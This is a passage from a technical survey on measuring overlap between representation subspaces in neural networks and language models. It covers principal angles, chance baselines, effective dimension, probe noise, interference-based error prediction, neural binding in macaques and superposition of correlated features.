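The smallest angle comes from a search for the closest pair, so it is much smaller than the angle between two typical random directions. Aubrun derives how the principal angles are distributed when q and d are both large. For two subspaces of equal dimension, with q at most d/2, the upper end of the distribution gives

largest cosine ≈ 2√((q/d)(1 − q/d))

With q = 19 and d = 4,096, this is a cosine of 0.136, or an angle of about 82°. Two random directions in the same space are typically about 89° apart. The next table gives the values for other dimensions.

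| Dimension of each subspace (q) | Smallest angle, d = 512 | Mean squared cosine, d = 512 | Smallest angle, d = 4,096 | Mean squared cosine, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79° | 0.010 | 86° | 0.001 |
| 19 | 68° | 0.037 | 82° | 0.005 |
| 50 | 54° | 0.098 | 77° | 0.012 |
| 100 | 38° | 0.195 | 72° | 0.024 |

The formula is slightly inaccurate for small subspaces. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) gives a more accurate approximation for the same cosines, which statisticians call canonical correlations. For q = 19, the median smallest angle is about 69° in 512 dimensions and 83° in 4,096. Only about 5% of random pairs would have a smallest angle below 67° and 82° respectively, so an angle even a few degrees below the median would be unusual.

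Simulating the chance level is even simpler and works for any summary of the overlap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how Llama calculates with cyclic concepts, uses 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces. Houghton and colleagues compare each overlap with those of 200 random subspaces of the same dimension, and treat an overlap above chance as real alignment and one below chance as real orthogonality. In six pretrained transformers, they found that the component a word keeps across grammatical classes was nearly orthogonal to the component that words of one class share. A third component, specific to the combination of word and class, overlapped with both.

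### Effective dimension

The chance formulas assume that every direction is equally likely, but a model's activations usually vary strongly along a few directions and very little along the rest. Subspaces estimated from such activations therefore tend to overlap more by chance than the formulas predict.

The *participation ratio* measures how much room there is. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the activations along their principal components. Then

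effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give an effective dimension of 10, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. The formula suits this purpose because it extends the earlier rule for random directions. If two vectors are drawn independently from a centred distribution with these variances, their squared inner product averages λ₁² + λ₂² + …, and the product of their squared lengths averages (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)². The squared cosine therefore averages roughly 1 divided by the effective dimension, which is 1/d when all d variances are equal.

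The two dimensions can differ greatly. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences to measure the participation ratio of three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector for use in search.

| Model | Nominal dimension | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 15.7 |
| BGE-base | 768 | 16.6 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 16.3 |

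With an effective dimension of 16, two unrelated sentence vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.25 after centring, compared with about 0.03 in 1,024 equally used dimensions. For two random 5-dimensional subspaces, reducing the dimension from 1,024 to 16 raises the expected mean squared cosine from 0.005 to 0.31 and lowers the median smallest angle from about 83° to about 32°, by Johnstone's approximation. A researcher who measured 40° and compared it with the angle expected in the nominal dimension would therefore report a striking alignment that may not exist.

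The figure of 16 calls for caution because all three models needed exactly 19 components to account for 99% of the variance, which is odd for models of such different sizes. This may reflect the sample of text, since sentences that fell into 20 tight clusters would give at most about 19 dimensions in any model. The participation ratio also ignores weak directions that can still separate items, so it is a better guide to the angles expected by chance than to retrieval errors. Barman and colleagues conclude that effective dimension determines how vulnerable a model is to interference, but their results don't fit this well. BGE-large still retrieved 99.8% of the target sentences among 40,000 distractors (stored sentences other than the one sought), whereas MiniLM, with almost the same effective dimension, retrieved under 5% among 1,000.

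A rougher estimate for the residual stream of generative models comes from *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), which reports that 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance in streams of around 5,000 dimensions. If 30 components account for a share s of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 30/s², so the effective dimension was at most about 190 where the share was 40% and 37 where it was 90%. With an effective dimension of 190, the chance level for two 19-dimensional subspaces would be a mean squared cosine of 0.1 and a smallest angle of roughly 53°, far below the 82° for 4,096 equally used dimensions. These activations came from all layers and tokens of six simple tasks, so the effective dimension for one layer and one kind of token may be quite different. It is best to calculate it from the same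 activations as the subspaces.

### Shared means and prompt clusters

Failing to centre the data can make completely separate items look aligned. Suppose one item's two values have the average vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and another item's have (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Without centring, each pair spans a plane that contains (1, 0, 0), so the smallest angle between the planes is 0° and the mean squared cosine is 0.5. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0, 0), leaves one item along (0, 1, 0) and the other along (0, 0, 1), at right angles.

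If the prompts fall into clusters, such as questions and stories, and the items are unevenly distributed over them, subtracting one overall mean leaves the difference between clusters in both subspaces. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract each cluster's own mean. To check whether centring affects the angles, one can calculate them with no centring, with one overall mean and with a mean per cluster.

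A shared component can also remain after centring. Sharma and colleagues compared five kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests that would infringe copyright. They took the differences in activations between matched prompts, one that the model refused and one that it complied with, and centred these differences. The subspaces for the five kinds still overlapped strongly, because all of them contained a component for the general decision to refuse. They then pooled all the kinds, found the two principal components that correlated best with the model's preference for refusing, and removed them. The remaining overlaps ranged from low to high, depending on which two kinds were compared.

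If later layers read the common component, it is a real source of crosstalk, and removing it hides part of the overlap. The size of the overlaps also depended on how many components Sharma and colleagues removed, although the ordering of the pairs stayed stable. The overlap is therefore worth reporting both with and without the common component.

### Noisy estimates

Averages over a limited number of prompts contain noise. In a large space, the noise in one estimate is almost orthogonal to the noise in another, so it lowers the measured overlap towards the chance level. Suppose an item's direction has length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and each coordinate of an activation carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average over 100 activations then contains noise with a squared length of about 4,096 × 0.01/100 = 0.41. Two such averages of the same direction have a cosine of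 about 1/1.41 = 0.71, so they appear to be 45° apart. With 1,000 activations each, the apparent angle is still 16°.

Splitting the prompts into halves reveals the problem. Estimate each item's direction separately in both halves and compare the two estimates. If the same item is 45° away from itself, a wide angle between two different items isn't evidence that the model keeps them apart. For single directions, we can even correct the result:

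corrected cosine = cosine between the items / √(first item's cosine with itself × second item's cosine with itself)

The cosine between the items should be computed across different halves, because noise in shared activations may not be independent. In this example, a true cosine of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35, or 69° instead of 60°. Dividing by 0.71 restores 0.5. Whole subspaces have no equally simple correction, but the overlap of a subspace with itself across halves gives the value to expect for identical subspaces.

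Houghton and colleagues use the same principle to measure a component's size. They multiply its estimates from the two halves instead of squaring a single estimate, so that independent noise cancels on average. They redraw the split 200 times to get a confidence interval.

### The choice of rank

The smallest angle between two subspaces depends on how many dimensions are kept, which is often a judgement. Adding a direction to either subspace can only lower the smallest angle or leave it unchanged, because there are more pairs of directions to compare. Keeping 50 directions instead of 5 will usually give a smaller angle, even if the extra directions are noise. The mean squared cosine can rise or fall as directions are added.

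Some overlap is inevitable between subspaces of high rank. Mehendale and Chopra compared 89-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space at different stages of training. Any two such subspaces share at least 89 + 89 − 128 = 50 dimensions, and random ones had a mean cosine of 0.773. When the network first reached 95% accuracy on new sums, its subspace had a mean cosine of 0.837 with the final one, which is high but only slightly above chance.

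A *rank sweep* repeats the measurement at several ranks and plots each result alongside the chance level for that rank. An overlap that stays far from chance over a range of ranks is more convincing than one measured at a single rank. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, keep two dimensions per behaviour, so their scores describe only the strongest part of each.

### Probe weights and shuffled labels

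A researcher who has probes but not the representation vectors can still estimate the angles between those vectors. If the items vary independently, multiplying the covariance matrix of the activations by a probe vector gives the representation vector, up to its length. For "cat" and "happy", each with a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by the exact probe for "cat", (1, −0.75), gives (1, 0), and the exact probe for "happy", (0, 1.25), gives (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the probes is −0.6, but the cosine between the recovered vectors is 0.6, which is the correct value. Class averages should give about the same angles, so a large disagreement suggests that the items were correlated or the probes were poorly trained.

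Training can also create overlap by itself, because probes fitted to the same activations tend to rely on the same strong directions. To estimate how much, researchers can shuffle each item's labels across the prompts, retrain both probes, recalculate the angles, and repeat this many times. The results give a chance level that already reflects the effective dimension, the clusters in the prompts and the training method. This chance level is approximate, because a probe trained on random labels fits noise and may use weaker directions than a successful one. Shuffling also doesn't turn probe vectors into representation vectors, so the covariance calculation is still needed.

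Principal angles can also compare reading directions with writing directions, the pair that determines crosstalk. Mehendale and Chopra compared them in a one-layer transformer. The directions that attention writes to and those that the MLP layer reads from had a mean cosine of 0.923, compared with 0.248 for random subspaces. The overlap was equally high in networks that had memorised their training examples without learning to add. High overlap shows that one part of a network can pass information to another, but whether that information helps or disturbs the answer depends on what the directions carry. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a test of whether models trained on two languages use such directions at all. The test removes the subspace estimated from one language while the model works in the other, then repeats this with random subspaces and with a subspace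 from a separately trained model.

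## How small angles lead to decoding errors

How often a readout fails depends on the noise in the activation and the choice of probe as well as the angle. At 30°, one probe can be right more than 99% of the time on an input that another probe almost always gets wrong.

### Two directions in a noisy activation

Suppose that two items each occupy one direction. Their representation vectors a₁ and a₂ have length 1 and form an angle θ, and the activation is

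h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + n

where n is noise with a standard deviation of σ along every direction. The noise stands for everything in the activation apart from the two items, including all other active features.

The simplest probe for item 1 is its own representation vector. The inner product of a₁ and a₂ is cos θ, so the readout is

a₁ · h = z₁ + z₂ cos θ + noise of size σ

The alternative is a probe that cancels item 2, built in the same way as the corrected probe for "cat". Removing the part of a₁ that lies along a₂ leaves a₁ − (cos θ)a₂, which has a length of sin θ and an inner product of 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ with a₁. Dividing it by sin²θ gives a probe b₁ of length 1/sin θ, which multiplies the noise by the same factor:

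b₁ · h = z₁ + noise of size σ/sin θ

For "cat" and "happy", cos θ is 0.6 and sin θ is 0.8, which gives the length of 1.25 found earlier.

The next table compares the two probes. Its last two columns give the false alarm rate for item 1 when only item 2 is active, assuming that σ is 0.1, each item is 0 or 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Angle | Crosstalk along own direction (cos θ) | Noise multiplier of cancelling probe (1/sin θ) | False alarms, own direction | False alarms, cancelling probe |
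|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.15 | 50% | 7 in a million |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2 | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 5.76 | over 99.9% | 19% |

Raising the first probe's threshold to 0.75 lowers its false-alarm rate to 0.6% at 60°. At 30°, however, the reading is 0.87 for item 2 alone and 1 for item 1 alone, so even a threshold halfway between them leaves a 25% error rate.

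The noise in the cancelling probe's estimate increases little until the angle is quite small. Below about 30°, halving the angle roughly doubles the noise. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, derive the same relationship for two values that a group of neurons represents together. The error variances of the two estimates add up to 2σ²/sin²θ. Without noise, a linear decoder recovers both values exactly at any angle except 0° and 180°, where the two directions lie on one line.

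Whether a small angle causes decoding errors therefore depends on the noise. At 10° with σ = 0.1, the cancelling probe has a false-alarm rate of 19%. At the same angle with σ = 0.01, the threshold is 8.7 standard deviations away and false alarms practically never occur. The threshold is also about 8.7 standard deviations away at 1° with σ = 0.001.

In a residual stream, much of the noise comes from other active features. By the earlier estimate for random directions, 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.07, and 400 produce 0.31. A cancelling probe for two items 30° apart doubles both standard deviations. The false-alarm rate is still only about 0.02% with 20 active features, but with 400 it rises from 5.5% to 21%. An overlap that is harmless in a short, simple prompt can therefore cause errors in a complicated one.

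### A compromise between crosstalk and noise

Suppose the value of item 2 varies around zero with standard deviation s. The mean squared error for item 1 is then s²cos²θ + σ² with a probe along item 1's own direction and σ²/sin²θ with the cancelling probe. The cancelling probe is better when sin θ is larger than σ/s. If s = 1, it is better at angles above 5.7° for σ = 0.1 and above 30° for σ = 0.5. A model or a researcher can also use a probe with a direction between these two.

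The best linear probe subtracts only part of the overlap. If both items have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, it points along

a₁ − (cos θ/(1 + σ²)) a₂

Without noise, this is the direction of the cancelling probe. As the noise grows, the subtracted part shrinks and the probe turns back towards a₁. *Ridge regression*, a common way to train probes, produces a *regularised* probe by penalising its squared length, which has the same effect as extra noise. The table shows how well the compromise performs at an angle of 10°.

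| Noise (σ) | Probe | Response to item 1 | Response to item 2 | Noise multiplier | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Own direction | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | Cancelling | 1 | 0 | 5.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Best linear | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Own direction | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | Cancelling | 1 | 0 | 5.76 | 8.29 |
| 0.5 | Best linear | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

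Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so at the higher noise level both simple probes do worse than a guess that ignores the activation. The best probe responds almost equally to the two items, so it effectively outputs a little under half their sum.

A cancelling probe makes random errors, while a regularised probe shifts its estimate towards the other item's value, so its errors look like confusion between the two items. If a probe for Bob's trait also responds to Alice's, the penalty may be the cause, so a researcher should retrain the probe with a weaker penalty and more data before attributing the response to the model.

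### From directions to subspaces

Principal angles let us treat two subspaces as separate pairs of directions, because each principal direction in one subspace overlaps only with its partner in the other. A probe that reads item 1 along its i-th principal direction and cancels all of item 2 multiplies the noise by 1/sin θᵢ, where θᵢ is the i-th principal angle, so the smallest angle gives the largest multiplier.

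For the two planes with principal angles of 37° and 53°, the multipliers are 1.67 and 1.25. Suppose two values of item 1, such as "tall" and "brave", are a distance of 1 apart. After a decoder removes everything in the plane of item 2, they are 0.6 apart if they differ along the 37° direction and 0.8 apart if they differ along the 53° direction. With σ = 0.2, a decoder that picks the nearer value would confuse them 6.7% of the time in the first case and 2.3% in the second, compared with 0.6% if the planes were orthogonal.

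The smallest principal angle affects only values that differ mainly along the directions that form it. Twenty letters that differ along 19 directions could remain easy to tell apart even if another item shared one of those directions, so it helps to check which values differ along the closest pair.

Unrelated subspaces usually interfere little with decoding. Two random 19-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have a smallest angle of about 83°, which adds less than 1% to the noise. If the effective dimension is 190, the expected smallest angle falls to 53°, which adds 25%.

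### Why a system might keep some overlap

Right angles minimise errors, but Johnston and colleagues found that the angles in monkeys' brains are often smaller. They analysed 929 neurons from five reward-related brain regions in six macaques. On each trial, a monkey saw two gambles in turn, one on the left of a screen and one on the right, then chose one by looking at it. The gambles differed in the amount of juice and the probability of receiving it. To choose well, the monkey had to connect each value with the correct side, which is a binding problem like connecting a name with a trait.

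In each brain region, Johnston and colleagues estimated the direction along which neural activity varied with the value of the left offer, and did the same for the right offer. The correlation between the two directions was always lower than the researchers would expect from two noisy measurements of the same direction, but it was significantly above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex. They call such codes *semi-orthogonal*.

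If the brain used one direction for value on both sides and added a separate vector for each side, it could not tell which side had the higher offer. A high offer on the left and a low offer on the right would produce the sum high + low + left + right, and so would the reverse arrangement. Value directions at right angles would prevent this confusion, but a readout that had learned value from left offers would then be useless for right offers, and the monkey would have to relearn what the symbols mean for each side. A fully orthogonal code also needs a new subspace for every position that an offer can occupy.

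The value of cos θ measures both the harm and the benefit of overlap between the two offers' directions. When both offers are present, it is the crosstalk along an offer's own direction. When only the right offer is present, it is the share of the value signal that a readout trained on left offers recovers. At 60°, that share is one half, and a probe that cancels the crosstalk must tolerate only 15% more noise than at 90°. At 30°, the share is 87%, but the noise is double its level at 90°. Narrowing the angle from 90° to 60° therefore adds much less noise than narrowing it from 60° to 30°.

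Johnston and colleagues develop this trade-off for high and low values on each side. The *linear distance*, d_L, separates high from low in the same way on both sides. The *nonlinear distance*, d_N, comes from a component specific to each combination of value and side. In terms of these distances,

correlation between value directions = d_L² / (d_L² + d_N²)

How often a decoder swaps the two values depends only on d_N and the noise. A readout trained on one side and used on the other makes fewer errors as d_L grows and more as d_N grows. Binding can therefore be reliable even when the correlation is high. If d_L = 3 and d_N = 1, the correlation is 0.9, but the correct and swapped arrangements are still √2 apart. With noise of σ = 0.1, the boundary halfway between them is about seven standard deviations from each. The range of codes that keep both error rates low narrows as the number of features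 or possible values grows.

Three of the five regions balanced the two kinds of error fairly evenly. The ventral striatum favoured generalization, and the posterior cingulate cortex favoured binding. Classifiers trained on left offers and tested on right offers performed almost exactly as the theory predicted. The swap rates were calculated from the measured distances and had no similar direct test.

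Some evidence suggests that swaps affect behaviour. Johnston and colleagues trained decoders to tell which side had the better offer, using only trials in which the monkey chose correctly. In the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortices, these decoders did significantly worse when the monkey chose the lesser offer. A general lapse of attention should also have impaired decoders that tell whether the first or second offer was better, but these showed no significant decline. This analysis used only 12 recording sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate cortex. An earlier analysis, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, reports that monkeys chose more accurately in sessions with stronger orthogonalization.

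These findings are correlations, so they don't show that the brain keeps the overlap because it helps with generalization. But they are a reason not to assume that every overlap is a defect. A language model that stored "tall" in partly similar directions for Alice and Bob could reuse some of what it had learned about reading the trait.

### Forecasting failures from angles

If overlap causes errors, the angles between concepts should predict which combinations a model will get wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this on small trained transformers and on several language models. Their method, *adversarial concept search*, looks for difficult cases by comparing the representations of single concepts.

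Lu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect a link between small angles and decoding errors. First, in compressed sensing with noise, the number of dimensions that guarantees recovery grows with the overlap among the active features. Second, a model's linear probes may be imperfect. Garg and colleagues proved that accurate probes can exist even when representation vectors are close together, but nothing ensures that a model learns them. If a model's probe differs from an accurate one by a vector of length η, the extra error is at most η times the length of the activation, and the activation is longer when active features point in similar directions. This second effect is small for a pair of features. When both have the value 1, moving them from right angles to the same direction lengthens the activation by 41%, from 1.41 to 2. Magnified noise, which grows as 1/sin θ, could increase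 the error far more.

Lu and colleagues summarise the overlap with a *compositional interference* score. For each concept in a combination, they add the absolute cosines between its vector and those of the other concepts. The score is the largest of these sums. If three concepts have pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the sums are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 0.8. For two concepts, the score is the absolute cosine. Before computing it, they subtract the mean of each cluster of prompts. They also tried the smallest, largest and average cosine, which often predicted errors too, but less consistently.

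#### Small models and artificial commands

Lu and colleagues trained the small transformers on SCAN, a standard test in which a model translates short commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes two jumps. The models had residual streams of 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. The researchers varied the training data to cover between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands in the full training set, but kept the total number of training examples the same. To represent a concept such as "jump" or "twice", they averaged the activations from training commands that contained it.

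The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out commands, followed in brackets by the correlation between the score and a correct answer. A negative correlation means the model failed more often on commands with greater overlap.

| Training coverage | Width 8 | Width 12 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% (−0.07) | 70.3% (−0.28) | 79.4% (−0.18) | 79.2% (−0.22) |
| 8% | 46.8% (−0.12) | 96.3% (−0.16) | 95.7% (−0.17) | 95.7% (−0.18) |
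| 16% | 76.7% (−0.07) | 99.0% (−0.11) | 98.3% (−0.04) | 98.5% (−0.14) |
| 32% | 95.0% (−0.14) | 99.5% (−0.05) | 99.7% (−0.07) | 99.2% (−0.04) |
| 64% | 94.7% (−0.18) | 99.5% (+0.03) | 99.9% (−0.02) | 99.8% (−0.05) |
| 80% | 96.0% (−0.08) | 99.6% (+0.05) | 99.8% (+0.03) | 99.9% (−0.04) |

The few positive correlations occur in models that made almost no errors. Lu and colleagues base their conclusions on models with accuracy between 20% and 99%, in which the correlation is always negative but never strong.

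They also ranked the commands by score and measured how well the ranking predicted failures, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is roughly the average share of real failures among the top-ranked examples. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the overall failure rate for a random one. For the model of width 12 with 4% coverage, the area was 0.46 and the failure rate was 0.30. For width 8 and 16% coverage, the area was only 0.26 and the failure rate was 0.23. The ranking was significantly better than chance in all 11 settings for which they report the test.

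#### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question combines two simpler ones. For instance, "When was the author of *1984* born?" combines "Who wrote *1984*?" and "When was George Orwell born?" Lu and colleagues used 26 sets of such questions and kept only those for which the model answered both simple questions correctly. This means a wrong answer to the combined question could not be because the model lacked either fact.

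They took the activation at the last token of each simple question and calculated the cosine between the two activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, they sorted the questions into bins by this cosine, and the correlation between cosine and accuracy across bins was −0.855. The table includes two other models. Its last column gives the correlation between a bin's accuracy and its rank from highest to lowest cosine, so a positive value means that accuracy rises as the cosine falls.

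| Model | Failure rate | Area under precision–recall curve | Correlation across single questions | Correlation across bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 | 0.885 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 | 0.914 |

In OLMo and Qwen, the trend was slightly uneven among the top 10% of scores, possibly because some overlap helps.

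The result depends on the centring. Without it, the correlation across single questions in Llama changed sign, to +0.178, and the ranking was slightly worse than chance at finding failures. Lu and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Questions from different pairs of clusters had different typical cosines and accuracies, but within each pair, higher scores still went with lower accuracy. This supports their explanation, although they identified the clusters in Llama by inspecting plots. They used an automatic clustering method for OLMo and Qwen, which makes those results more convincing on this point.

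They then tried to predict average accuracy on a whole set of questions from the overlap between two subspaces, one for each type of simple question. The correlation was −0.61 in Llama, but the correlations in OLMo (−0.36) and Qwen (−0.25) were weaker and not significant.

#### Facts in other languages

Another test concerned facts that a model can recall in English but may not recall in another language. Earlier research suggests that models often retrieve such facts through a representation shared between languages, then produce the answer in the target language. Lu and colleagues therefore treated the fact and the language as two concepts that the model must combine.

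A vector from the English question represents the fact, and a subspace that captures 99% of the variation in activations from 1,200 passages of ordinary text represents the language. The score is the sum of the absolute cosines between the fact vector and each basis vector of this subspace. Unlike principal angles, this sum depends on the choice of basis. If the fact vector has a cosine of 0.6 with one basis vector and 0 with the rest, the score is 0.6, but rotating the basis so that two basis vectors share the overlap equally raises it to 0.85.

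In Llama-3.2-3B, a higher score went with lower accuracy in all ten languages that Lu and colleagues tested. Across individual facts, the correlation ranged from −0.29 for Dutch to −0.08 for Chinese. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.42 for Dutch, compared with a failure rate of 0.22, and 0.77 for Korean, compared with 0.71. They analysed each language separately, so differences in overall difficulty between languages can't explain these results.

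When the test was repeated in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking was better than chance in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, and significantly so in 18. The exception was Chinese in Qwen. Qwen's training data contain much Chinese text, so the model may retrieve facts in Chinese directly, without the step through English that the method assumes.

Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals, were again less reliable. On held-out facts, these correlations range from −0.68 for Ukrainian to +0.11 for Vietnamese, and five of the ten are significant, although Lu and colleagues describe them as negative in every language.

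### Other explanations for the correlation

The correlation of −0.855 overstates how well the score predicts correctness on individual questions, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between them. Suppose accuracy rises evenly over ten equal bins, from 8% in the bin with the highest scores to 35% in the bin with the lowest. The correlation is then exactly −1 across bins but only −0.21 across single questions, which is almost the same as Llama's figure. A relationship of this size is useful for assembling a difficult test set, since accuracy differs more than fourfold between the extreme bins. It predicts the result on any one question poorly, because the score accounts for only about 4% of the variance in correctness. The OLMo results confirm that the two correlations measure different things, since OLMo's is higher than Llama's across bins and lower across questions.

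Lu and colleagues chose the layer on development data and tested on other examples, so picking the best of many layers did not inflate the correlation. They claim that the method needs no combined examples, but someone must still run and grade some to find the right layer. The chosen layers were mostly in the middle of the model, which fits the idea that interference matters where a model combines concepts, though Lu and colleagues call that interpretation suggestive rather than conclusive.

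A more serious difficulty is that training data could influence both angle and accuracy. Concepts that are common in training may get more distinct directions, and the model is also trained more on using them. Angle and accuracy would then be correlated even if the overlap caused no errors. Linear maps fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, which is some evidence that frequency affects geometry.

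Lu and colleagues ran several controls on the SCAN models, whose training data they knew completely:

- **Command length:** They compared only commands with the same number of concepts. The relationship generally remained, but it was weaker for commands with two concepts. Many failures there came from misreading an operator, such as turning "jump twice" into three jumps.
- **Frequency and co-occurrence:** They measured how often a command's concepts appeared in training, separately and together. The interference score had a stronger correlation with accuracy than either measure in 11 of 13 settings. For the model of width 12 with 4% coverage, the correlations were −0.28 for the score, −0.11 for frequency and −0.14 for co-occurrence.
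- **Random seed:** They trained models of width 32 on identical data and changed only the random seed, then kept the 75 models with an accuracy below 99%. For each model, they compared its own ranking of difficult commands with those from the 74 others.

The frequency comparison considers each predictor separately, so it doesn't show how well the score predicts errors when frequency is held constant. Commands made of frequent concepts failed slightly more often, the opposite of what one would expect if practice made concepts easier to combine. SCAN may therefore be a poor model of how frequency works in natural text.

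The seed experiment is the most informative control because its models share the same training data, so the data can't explain differences between them. On average, a model's own ranking came 42nd out of 75, with 1st being the worst, compared with 38th expected by chance. It therefore beat about 55% of the rankings imported from other models. The difference from chance is statistically significant (p = 0.008), so a model's particular geometry contains information about its own errors. The advantage is small either because most of what the score predicts is common to all models trained on the same data, or because the models, with a mean accuracy of 98.6%, made too few errors for a precise comparison.

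Lu and colleagues did not run the frequency, co-occurrence and seed controls on the large models. They point out that pretraining data are usually unavailable and that counting concepts in them takes a lot of computation. But OLMo's training data are public, so a study of that model could at least check whether famous authors or common relations account for the result. This matters because the activation at the end of "author of *1984*" probably reflects the book and author as well as the relation. Its angle with the next question's activation could vary with how much the model has learned about Orwell.

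The score also leaves out the directions that the model's later layers read from. If those layers read each concept along its own direction, crosstalk should increase in proportion to the cosine. If they cancel the other concept, errors should stay rare until the angle becomes small and then rise steeply. Plotting accuracy against the angle instead of the ranking position could help distinguish these cases, but only an experiment that changes the overlap directly could show that the overlap causes the errors.

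## When overlap between features does harm

The harm from an overlap between two features depends on how often they occur together, which the cosine between their directions doesn't measure. Features that never occur together can't distort each other's values, although one may still make the other seem present when it isn't. When features usually occur together, the overlap can even make their readings more accurate.

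### One angle and three rates of co-occurrence

If two features, such as "cat" and "happy", have representation vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, reading feature 1 along its own direction gives z₁ + 0.6z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the features' values. If each value is 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the readout is 0.6 too high whenever z₂ is 1. The squared error is 0.36 on those inputs and 0.036 on average, no matter how often the features occur together.

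How often the two features occur together determines which inputs have the error. If they never occur together, all of the error is false readings of feature 1 on inputs that don't contain it. If both are active on 9% of inputs, nine tenths of the error is on inputs that do contain feature 1, where the reading is 1.6 instead of 1.

A model can adjust to either pattern. The next table gives the expected squared error of three readouts: the plain inner product, the inner product after the best rescaling and shift, and the same with a ReLU at the end. Always guessing the average value would give an error of 0.09.

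| Inputs with both features | Plain readout | Rescaled and shifted | Rescaled and shifted, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 9% (usually together) | 0.036 | 0.0028 | 0.0026 |

If the features never occur together, the best ReLU readout subtracts 0.6 from the inner product, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by 2.5. An inner product of 1 stays 1 and an inner product of 0.6 becomes 0, so the readout makes no errors.

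If features 1 and 2 usually occur together, the best linear readout of feature 1 multiplies the inner product by about 0.63. When both are active, the readout is 1.01, and feature 2 contributes 0.38 of that. This crosstalk is useful because feature 1 is likely to be present when feature 2 is. But when the features occur separately, the readout is 0.63 instead of 1 for feature 1 alone, and 0.38 instead of 0 for feature 2 alone.

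With a ReLU, the independent pair has the largest error. Its features occur together too often for the overlap to be negligible, but neither predicts the other.

The table shows errors in a feature's value. If only the feature's presence mattered, a threshold of 0.8 on the plain readout would classify all three cases correctly, since there is no noise. A probe orthogonal to feature 2 would also remove every error, so the example matters mainly when the model has too few dimensions for such probes.

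### Correlated features in compressed text

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* bases two definitions on this difference. Overlapping features are in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover them to a chosen accuracy, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. The measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the feature's variance. In the example, a linear readout along feature 1's own direction reaches an R² of 0.97 for the pair that usually occurs together. For the pair that never does, it reaches 0.71, and adding a ReLU raises this to 1.

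Linear superposition works when a few patterns of co-occurrence account for most of the variation in the data. A linear network that writes and reads each feature along the same vector can reconstruct every feature exactly if it has as many dimensions as there are patterns, even when the vectors are short. A feature whose vector has a squared length of 0.3 then contributes 30% of its own reconstructed value, and crosstalk from correlated features contributes the other 70%.

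Short vectors also need smaller weights. A network that relies on a ReLU to remove crosstalk needs vectors of length about 1, so the squared lengths of 10,000 features add up to about 10,000. In the ideal linear solution with 200 dimensions, the sum is only 200. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours linear superposition.

The researchers first trained small networks on 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, as months do in a text. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, where neighbours overlapped. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the negative crosstalk within each pair. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own dimension.

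They then used real text, in a setting they call *Bag-of-Words Superposition*. Each sample records only which of 10,000 frequent words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. They trained the ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition* on 1.6 million samples to compress each list of words and reconstruct it.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" lay near the months it occurs with. Given "Christmas" alone, the network returned a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test samples that contained the word, crosstalk from words such as "December" improved the reconstruction. Reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network hardly reconstructed the word when it occurred alone, but reached an R² above 0.5 on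 ordinary samples.

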